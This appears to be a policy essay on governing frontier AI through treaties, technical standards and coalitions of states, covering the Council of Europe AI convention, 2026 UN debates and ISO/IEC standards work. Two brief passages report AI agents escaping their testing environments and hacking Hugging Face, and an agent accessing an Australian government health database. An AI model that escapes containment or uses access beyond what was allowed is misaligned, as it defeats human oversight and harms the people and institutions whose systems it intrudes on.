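# Treaties, technical standards and coalitions of states as combined tools for governing advanced AI

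## The three tools and the jobs that governing advanced AI requires

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A small number of firms in a few countries develop these models, but people almost everywhere use them, which makes them hard for any one government to regulate. A national law often does not reach developers abroad, and a developer that finds the law too strict may move its work elsewhere. States have faced the same difficulty with ships, aircraft, radio and nuclear weapons, and have responded with binding treaties, technical standards that firms and regulators adopt, and coalitions of the willing, which are groups of states that act together without waiting for the rest.

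Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, describes the international governance of AI as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. He adds that private firms make many of the important decisions about what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. States still have some power over those firms. American export controls on advanced chips, for instance, limit who can get the computing power to train a frontier model. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governments still set the agenda and settle the text of international commitments, however many companies take part in the talks. Both can be right, because governments write the international rules while firms control most of what those rules cover. An agreement among states therefore has little effect unless it changes what companies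 do.

### Treaty, standard, coalition

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "convention", "protocol" or "pact" can be a treaty. Once in force, a treaty binds the states that have consented to it. For example, the 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations bars police from searching a foreign embassy's files. Companies are not parties to treaties, and a treaty normally applies to them only through the laws of the states that are.

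A technical standard is a published specification of how to build, test, document or manage something. It is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. A4 paper is one: an office in Lisbon can order paper from Finland and know that it will fit the printer, though no treaty obliges the mill to cut it to that size. (Lawyers also use "standard" for a deliberately loose rule, such as a ban on reckless driving. A technical standard is nearly the opposite of that.)

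A coalition of the willing, also called a minilateral arrangement, is a group of states, sometimes with firms, that goes ahead without universal agreement. From 2009, for example, navies that wanted to contribute ships patrolled against pirates off Somalia without waiting for others to join. Natorski contrasts such groups with multilateralism, in which states coordinate under general principles and through inclusive, settled institutions.

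These categories overlap because "treaty" and "standard" describe the form of a rule, while "coalition" describes who takes part. A coalition of five states can sign a treaty among themselves or adopt a standard that somebody else wrote.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists have a more exact way to compare international rules. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, place each rule on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision is the degree to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct that it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which states have given third parties, such as courts or international agencies, the authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and possibly to make further rules. Each is a matter of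 more or less, and each can vary without the others. For a summary table they reduce the scale to high and low:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreements (most) | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
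| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of 7 (a club of rich democracies) | Low | Low | Low |

Treaties appear in three of the five rows. They all impose obligations, but even these can be soft. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Precision matters more between states than within them because there are few international courts to settle what a vague rule means, so the governments it is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. A precise rule need not be strict, though. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. A "drive slowly" sign may slow them down more than a limit of 55.

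Delegation is "low" in the row for technical standards because no court rules on whether a firm has followed a voluntary standard. But states often leave the writing of standards to specialised bodies. Abbott and colleagues mention the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which issue technical rules for aviation and food, often as recommendations. They place coordination standards near the middle of their separate scale for delegated rule-making.

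The Group of 7 is the closest thing in the table to a coalition of the willing. It scores low throughout, which fits an informal club. Other coalitions could score higher, because members can bind one another as tightly as they like.

Arrangements also change over time. The ozone regime started in 1985 with a binding but vague convention and gained precise rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Its members later added a procedure for dealing with non-compliance, though it is still well short of a court. Abbott and colleagues do not treat more legalization as inherently better. Sometimes states will accept only a looser form.

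### Six jobs

Proposals for governing AI often begin with an institution to copy, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency or the climate science panel. LawAI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts forty-nine proposals for new bodies into seven models, including building scientific consensus, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies and distributing benefits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses four functions: scientific understanding, norms and standards, shared access to the benefits, and collective security. States may want some of these for their own sake, but any arrangement meant to keep a dangerous technology within limits would have to do six jobs, whichever institution housed it.

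Governing advanced AI requires someone to set rules clear enough for a developer to know whether a given model falls under them, and to keep those rules current. For example, the European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in 2021, and lawmakers had to add generative AI to the text in a hurry before adopting it in 2024. Someone must also detect breaches, which for AI largely means finding out what a private company does on its own computers.

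Governance must then penalize breaches. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even a company that wants to be careful cannot credibly promise to stay careful under competitive pressure unless someone outside can enforce the promise. The power to enforce may be short-lived. In January 2025, the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of certain advanced models. By Chesterman's account, the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it.

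The arrangement also has to include the states that host the leading developers and control the supply of chips. Finally, states that had no part in writing the rule must be willing to accept it. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that only seven states, the members of the Group of 7, took part in all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred took part in none. Fairness is one reason their acceptance matters. Chesterman thinks perhaps the strongest reason is that a regime with wide gaps will not work against actors who can move or hide their location.

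The table shows how well each tool does each job. In the coalition column, a chokepoint is a widely needed supply, port or market that few actors control.

| Job | Treaty | Technical standard | Coalition of the willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a rule | Strong: it binds | Middling: exact but voluntary | Middling: quick, but for members only |
| Keep it current | Weak: changes usually need fresh consent | Strong: experts can revise it | Strong: few members to persuade |
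| Detect breaches | Middling: if the parties admit inspectors | Middling: defines what to check, gives no right to check it | Weak: sees little outside its own members |
| Make breaches costly | Middling: legal claims, but seldom a court | Weak: no penalty of its own | Middling: better if members hold a chokepoint |
| Bring in the states that matter | Middling: they may join, or not | Middling: firms can adopt it even where governments disagree | Weak: gathers those who already agree |
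| Win acceptance from those without a seat | Strong: if all states may negotiate and join | Middling: technical, but few take part in writing it | Weak: outsiders had no say |

These scores are based on the form of each tool, not its record, and several could change in light of that record. The least secure is probably the "strong" for standards on keeping a rule current, because it depends on a committee of experts working faster than AI changes, which is not assured. No tool scores "strong" on detecting breaches, penalizing them or bringing in the states that matter. How much these weaknesses matter depends on the kind of problem the states are trying to solve.

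### Coordination and free riding

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, distinguishes two reasons why states might want common rules. One is a coordination problem, in which states want to avoid a clash and more than one outcome would do. For example, it matters little which shape of electric plug a country chooses, but once its sockets have one shape, a manufacturer that sells another loses its customers at once. Stein calls such arrangements self-enforcing in a strict sense, meaning that the loss is immediate and comes from the deviation itself, not from a punishment that others may impose later. Countries can still quarrel beforehand over whose plug to adopt, because the side that gets its way doesn't have to convert.

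Free riding means enjoying the safety that others provide without contributing to it. The textbook case is the prisoners' dilemma. Suppose that two states can each hold back from building a dangerous system. Each would most like to go ahead while the other holds back, followed by both holding back, both going ahead, and holding back alone. Each state therefore does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, so both go ahead and end up with a result they like less than mutual restraint. A promise to hold back does not change these preferences. Stein concludes that this kind of cooperation, unlike coordination, needs ways to watch for cheating and ensure compliance.

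Some AI safety problems are like agreeing on a standard electrical plug, where each party benefits from using the same design as the others. Testing methods mostly fit this description. If two laboratories use different methods to measure how much a model can assist a cyberattack, nobody can compare the results, and each laboratory gains from a common method once the others use it. The same is true of incident report formats. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists shared evaluation practices, technical standards and incident reporting among the measures that may help with collective-action problems, if they cover the actors and activities that pose the hazard.

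An agreed format for reporting failures does not ensure that companies report them. A company that reports its own failure suffers the embarrassment, while its competitors also learn from the report. Agreeing on the format is therefore a coordination problem, while honest reporting is closer to a free-rider problem. Standards in general can involve either problem. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) separates standards that become more useful as more people use them from standards that curb harm to others, and argues that the two call for different kinds of governance. A shared test for dangerous capabilities is of the first kind. A score that a model must reach before release is of the second kind, because it restrains the developer and takes time and money to meet.

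Restraining development is the hardest of these jobs. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reviews the usual remedies and finds that each leaves an obstacle in place. Under voluntary self-regulation, every laboratory still has a reason to defect, and a treaty would still have to be enforced. The paper rates AI development high or extreme on all five of its conditions for this kind of tragedy, though the ratings are the authors' judgment, not measurements.

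Whether restraint in AI is a prisoners' dilemma or an assurance problem depends on how governments rank the possible outcomes. That ranking is open to dispute, and it depends partly on their beliefs about the danger, which can change. A government may come to believe that an uncontrollable system would harm its own country as much as any other. It would then prefer mutual restraint even to going ahead alone, and its remaining worry would be whether the others were really holding back. Stein calls arrangements for situations like this assurance regimes and gives extradition treaties as an example. The parties mainly need these regimes to provide reliable information about one another, and punishment matters less.

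The distinction also affects where to start. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that uniform global standards with binding enforcement are unrealistic under present mistrust. It proposes that coordination can begin locally, through bilateral agreements or groups of laboratories, and spread through overlapping coalitions as trust grows. This is persuasive for test methods, because a method becomes more valuable as more people use it. It is much less persuasive for restraint, because the states that hold back bear the burden while states outside the coalition share the added safety without giving anything up.

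### The regime complex

Nobody is designing these arrangements as a whole. Political scientists call the usual result a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with none in overall charge. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of climate change, whose regime complex includes a framework treaty, the Montreal Protocol, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks, the G20 and a network of cities. Different bodies can take on different jobs with different members, and some can start work before any treaty exists. But the lack of coordination leads to gaps and duplication, and a state that dislikes one forum can turn to another or found a rival.

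AI governance is already spread across many forums. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 inventory of more than a hundred institutions and compares fifteen prominent instruments and bodies. Only one of the fifteen, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, is a treaty devoted to AI. The paper also finds a political divide between bodies that admit members on the basis of shared values, which concentrate on rights and safety, and bodies open to every state, which give more room to sovereignty and development. A division of labour between forums is harder to arrange when the forums also represent different political camps.

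Scholars disagree about how much to expect from such a patchwork. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider it weak but think strengthening it is the most desirable and realistic course. *Governing in Complexity*, a general study of global governance, found that such patchworks are most robust when they have some hierarchy and the major states agree on overall goals, with climate as a clear example. AI governance has no such hierarchy, and the major states at best partly agree on goals.

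AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches in the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes movement on three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's own new processes, which are open to all and might eventually bring the other efforts together. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

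## Binding international law: how it works and where it fails

States consent to a treaty in several steps, often over many years. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear test explosions, has had problems at most of these steps.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

Negotiators often work by consensus, so a single government can block a text. India did this to the test ban at the disarmament conference in Geneva, and the treaty's supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly for adoption. But states left out of the talks because they are difficult may then stay out of the treaty. The legal scholars Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, give the example of the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Brazil stayed out until 2022 and India longer, partly because neither had helped negotiate it. Talks are also expensive. *The WHO FCTC's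 lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which looks back on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, warns that talks can collapse or end in an unworkable text, and that any benefits come much later.

A state that signs a treaty normally takes on only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. It can end that duty by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court.

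A state usually becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, giving formal consent after whatever approval its constitution requires. An American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Governments can also change between signature and ratification, and the new government may not support the treaty.

Ratification by one state has little effect until enough others ratify to meet the threshold for entry into force, which each treaty sets for itself. The nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have never ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would let either one block it in the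 same way. A lower threshold could bring the treaty into force sooner, but perhaps only among states that have no frontier AI developers.

A state may also join a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state. Dozens of states joined the 1979 convention on discrimination against women this way, and some exempted themselves from any provision that conflicts with religious law. The law of treaties forbids reservations that defeat a treaty's purpose, but in practice the other parties mostly judge for themselves whether a reservation does so. Negotiators can ban reservations altogether, but some states may then refuse to join.

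Next, each state has to put the treaty into its own law. British courts, for example, generally cannot apply a treaty until Parliament has legislated. If a state ratifies the treaty but passes no law, it is in breach, and its regulators have no rule to enforce against developers on its territory. Enforcing the law also requires an agency whose staff can assess a frontier model.

A party that believes another has broken a treaty usually has to negotiate. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1986 Nicaragua won a case there over American support for armed rebels. The United States rejected the judgment and then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Even the World Trade Organization, whose agreements delegate a high degree of authority, lost its working appeals body in 2019 because the United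 States had blocked new appointments.

Finally, most treaties let a party leave. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was withdrawing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006. A state can also lose its membership. The Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022) reports that Russia's membership of that convention ended six months after the organisation excluded it. Exit clauses make governments more willing to join. For AI they leave a gap, because a party could buy the chips and build the data centres while obeying every rule, and give notice only when it was ready to train the forbidden system.

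### Framework conventions

States that agree on a problem but not on what to do about it often begin with a framework convention. Villalobos and Maas define this as a treaty, generally open to all states, that sets out broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. These duties are binding even though they are vague. The convention normally also states the objectives of the whole regime, and it sets up a conference of the parties, which meets regularly and organises the negotiation of protocols. The alternative is for states to write a separate, more detailed treaty for each issue, which Villalobos and Maas call the piecemeal approach.

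One argument for a framework convention on AI is that the political divide is likely to produce two rival treaties if current trends continue. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with obligations light enough to protect their lead. China might lead a second group of countries that feel excluded and put more weight on sharing the benefits. A framework convention could keep both camps in one treaty by including both concerns and leaving the details for later. It would also assure every party of a place in the later negotiations.

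Villalobos and Maas also argue that a detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades, because nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do in ten years and multilateral treaties are very hard to amend. A framework convention lets states wait for better evidence. In the meantime, governments can adopt stricter rules at home, because the convention sets only minimum standards.

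Villalobos and Maas concede that other governments may treat that minimum as all they need to do, and that protocols tend to come slowly. The table gives the time between each convention's entry into force and that of a later agreement under it.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |
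| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol on biosafety (2003) | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources (2014) | 21 years |
| Tobacco control (2005) | Protocol on illicit trade (2018) | 13 years |
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Under 4 months |

The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose work Villalobos and Maas draw on, thinks the delay occurs because states choose a framework convention when they are deadlocked, and they are still deadlocked when they start writing the protocol. The ozone regime avoided this problem, but its negotiators were dealing with a short list of chemicals from a few manufacturers, and scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole only weeks after governments had signed the convention. Frontier AI also has few producers, but governments are much further from agreeing on the harm.

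Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid, with detailed duties where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste similarly regulated shipments in detail and left liability to a later protocol. Their proposed AI convention would also list the protocols that parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. An institution would check compliance from the start, and states could make access to their markets conditional on meeting international risk management standards.

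This is a sensible repair, but it needs issues on which states agree. Villalobos and Maas find them in two 2024 General Assembly resolutions that endorse "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in what they see as growing support for banning some types of system. Supporting the resolutions requires almost nothing of a government, but accepting the bans would require a great deal, since one of those they suggest covers highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning, which the leading developers are eager to build.

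### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties agree to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. They must also assess and reduce risks, consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, and give people a way to complain when an AI system has violated their rights.

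The convention leaves each government to choose the measures. Parties report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other agreed peaceful means. There are no inspectors and no court with automatic jurisdiction. The convention allows almost no reservations, but this matters less because the text already contains exemptions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. National defence is outside the convention's scope. So is research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

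The research exemption is a problem for anyone worried about loss of control, because some of the risk arises during testing. The Center on International Cooperation, citing a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of its testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Governments could disagree about whether tests like these threaten rights and therefore fall under the convention, and no court would have automatic authority to settle the question.

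The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party can either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. In the declarations recorded so far in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the main obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the European Union said it would apply the main obligations through its existing AI Act. In the EU, the convention therefore mostly confirms what companies already had to do under European law.

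As of late October 2026, the same database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but not China. Albania signed most recently, in June. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026, twenty months after signing it and following a vote in the European Parliament. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the result as 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions.

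The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and can take effect no sooner than three months after it has them. The EU counts as one of the five but not towards the three, because it is not a member state. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that October list, the convention could not have taken effect before February 2027.

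Villalobos and Maas also think that the convention neglects risks from more advanced models and that most of its duties repeat well-established international rules. Outsiders can join only with the unanimous consent of the parties, so the convention is unlikely to become the basis for a worldwide regime.

### What international law already requires

States owe one another some duties even without an AI treaty. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaches an international obligation must end the breach and repair the damage. It is responsible for the conduct of its officials and of people acting on its instructions or under its control. A private laboratory normally falls into neither group, so its conduct does not count as that of the state where it operates.

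The state may still be responsible for failing to prevent harm. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The duty of due diligence comes from this and later cases. It requires a state to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court called this standard stringent and held that it can require governments to regulate private companies.

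This duty plausibly covers AI. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. If a similar intrusion did serious damage, the United States would probably not be responsible for the intrusion itself, but Australia could ask whether the United States had known of the danger and acted as a careful government would.

Australia would have trouble getting an answer. No settled practice establishes what a careful government does about frontier models, and Australia would have to prove both the harm and its cause. It would also need a court with jurisdiction, and the United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction after the dispute with Nicaragua. Due diligence also works largely through claims made after the damage, which help little if the damage is irreversible. Its main value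 may be to give states a legal basis for asking what a government is doing now.

The UN Security Council can act faster. The UN Charter requires all member states, including the great majority that have no seat on the Council, to carry out its decisions. A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Council usually deals with a particular war or crisis, but in 2004 it used this power to write general rules. Resolution 1540 requires every state to prohibit private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to enforce that prohibition, and to control related materials. A Council committee collects reports on what states have done to comply.

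The resolution took effect without signature, ratification or a threshold for entry into force, but domestic implementation still depends on each state's will and means. Some governments also objected that fifteen states were legislating for everyone else.

Resolution 1540 already has some bearing on AI. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a study of the law on made-to-order DNA and RNA, lists it among the binding rules against biological weapons. These rules do not mention synthetic biology, but lawyers generally read international law as applying whatever technology is used. By the same reasoning, a state must prohibit terrorist groups from making biological weapons whether or not an AI model helps them. A duty to test the model before release is much harder to read into the resolution.

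### Whether treaties change what states do

A treaty can be in force everywhere and still change nothing. The broadest evidence on this is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, the team searched eleven databases over ten years, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. It then ran a meta-analysis that pooled the estimates from the 82 higher-quality studies.

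Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. These are averages across the treaties studied, and some environmental treaties may have succeeded, with the Montreal Protocol the usually cited example. A treaty restraining frontier AI would look more like a security or environmental agreement than a trade agreement, which is a bad sign for its effectiveness.

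In their synthesis, Hoffman and colleagues also make an exception for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that such mechanisms could make treaties in the weaker fields more effective. Enforcement here can take place outside a court, since *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the published plan for a related review, groups "naming and shaming" with fines and legal penalties.

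Enforcement clauses are not assigned to treaties at random, so it is uncertain whether the clauses themselves improve compliance. States may accept them mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, and researchers could then mistake the effect of that intention for an effect of the clause.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised a broader form of this problem in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had observed that states keep most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his colleagues replied that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance shows only that the treaties are shallow. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would do without it. As a treaty gets deeper,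 states gain more by cheating, and stronger enforcement is needed to sustain cooperation.

The best reply to the selection objection compares states that were alike before they signed. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments went on to restrict them less. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, attributed most of this to selection, since the Fund had encouraged governments to accept the rule once they were ready to keep it. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect. Matching can only account for measured differences, so the dispute is not fully settled. But the result suggests that selection does not explain the whole effect,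 at least in finance, where Hoffman and colleagues also found effects.

Accounting for which states join does not improve the results in the weaker fields either. If the states most inclined to comply are the ones that join, a simple comparison overstates a treaty's effect, and most of these treaties did not look effective even then. The comparison can instead understate the effect when governments with poor records sign for show, as some probably do with human rights treaties. For AI, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument matters most for a treaty that demands real restraint, because such a treaty would need the enforcement that states have been least willing to grant.

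### The United Nations in 2026

The UN's work on AI has so far produced no binding rule. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can compare views. Neither body can oblige a state to do anything. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, welcomed both as a significant step forward (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report at a UN briefing before the first Dialogue, which the UN scheduled for Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

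The Security Council can bind states, and France used its presidency to bring frontier AI before it on 23 September. France argued that AI is a matter of international security for the Council because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Bengio told the meeting that no country can contain the risks alone, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for international safeguards.

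The American response went further than the warning against a drift toward global governance. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Kratsios did not see worries about control as a reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered allies and partners a share in the technology's benefits. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, took nearly the opposite view and promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

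China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that exclusive technological blocs would hurt smaller countries and split technical standards, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He called for an early global framework with broad consensus and invited states to join the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that in November he repeated the point about the UN and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security". This warning was an implicit criticism of American export controls.

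Russia objects to using the Council as the forum. According to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), its UN mission argued that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to impose a self-serving approach at the expense of more inclusive specialised bodies. Russia instead took its own text to the General Assembly, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that one of the Assembly's main committees adopted the text in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

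The United States opposes new structures, Russia opposes the forum, and each has a veto, so a broad Council resolution on frontier AI looks out of reach. A narrow one on misuse by private groups, similar to Resolution 1540, has better prospects. Fu himself called for firm action against terrorists and criminal gangs that use AI. A framework convention would need far wider agreement, and the November vote is discouraging. The Russian text is non-binding, excludes military uses and calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of AI systems, yet 99 states declined to vote for it.

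## Technical standards and voluntary codes: how they work and where they fail

A technical standard needs no ratification, and no single government can block one. The most widely used international standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. In 2017 they set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42. Companies can also make promises directly, in voluntary codes that governments broker. Both routes can be faster than a treaty, but neither binds a company that chooses not to take part.

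### From proposal to publication

Work on a standard starts with a proposal form. In 2024, the Bureau of Indian Standards circulated one calling for guidance on the risks of generative AI. According to the form, no existing standard divided responsibility among the organisations involved in a generative AI system, some of which cannot control the risks at every stage.

Under the ISO/IEC directives (2026), national bodies normally have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal. Work begins if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, nominate experts. The experts form a working group and write a draft. ISO describes them as independent, not as national delegates, but their employers usually pay for their time.

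The draft then goes to the whole committee, which normally has eight weeks to comment. The chair looks for consensus, which means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a substantive issue. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, and the directives state that sustained opposition is not a veto. A single country therefore can't block a standard just by refusing to agree, the way India could block the nuclear test ban in Geneva.

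Next, all the national bodies vote over 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. If the committee then makes technical changes, the text usually goes to a final six-week vote before publication.

The default voting and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months. Training slides from Standard Norge, the Norwegian standards body, show that the shortest path takes nine months. The central office cancels any project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, unless the committee has obtained an extension of up to a year.

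A committee that wants to publish faster can issue a Technical Specification instead, which skips the 12-week vote on the draft and needs one eight-week ballot. The 2024 proposal on generative AI, now called TS 25568, seems to have taken this route, but it was still a committee draft two years later.

Standards are also slow to revise. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they may start sooner.

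### Who takes part and who pays

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs SC 42's secretariat. Indiplomacy reported that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States and China, attended the committee's April 2026 meeting in Singapore. ISO lists outside organisations in liaison with the committee, including the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. Most of these organisations can propose work and nominate experts, but only national bodies can vote.

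The fees for taking part in standards work are low, but the work takes a lot of time. A large technology company can send engineers to several working groups for years, which a consumer group usually cannot. ISO and IEC also depend partly on selling their standards, so most of them are behind a paywall. This is a problem for standards meant to protect the public, because a journalist or a small developer has to pay to read the requirements.

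### What exists for frontier models

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how organisations manage AI. A company that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An outside auditor can then certify the company, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's procedures but doesn't establish that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on model capabilities.

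Standards for testing models and reporting incidents would make test results and incident reports comparable between companies. The table shows that international work on both is at an early stage. Its ISO/IEC entries come from the committee's programme as ISO listed it in June 2026.

| Subject | Project | Stage in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing an organisation that uses or builds AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Published |
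| Addressing the risks of generative AI | ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Committee draft |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Approved project, no committee draft |
| Testing systems that generate text | ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Approved project, no committee draft |
| Data to include in an incident report | ISO/IEC 25870 | Approved project, no committee draft |
| Managing risks unique to frontier AI | INCITS 594 (United States) | Looking for participants |

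Only the American project is specifically about frontier AI. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join the project and described its aim as a framework for managing risks such as advanced cyberattacks and biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, supports the work.

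Governments have so far given standards more attention than incident reporting. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but fewer than 30% had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

China has moved faster at home. A mandatory national standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and a recommended one on the security of generative AI services followed two months later. The security standard grew out of a 2024 specification that set pass marks. For example, at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions had to be acceptable. Most of the 31 risks in the specification concerned content, such as political material and discrimination, rather than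 dangerous capabilities. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the second version of a voluntary framework for dangerous capabilities in July 2026, but it is not a national standard.

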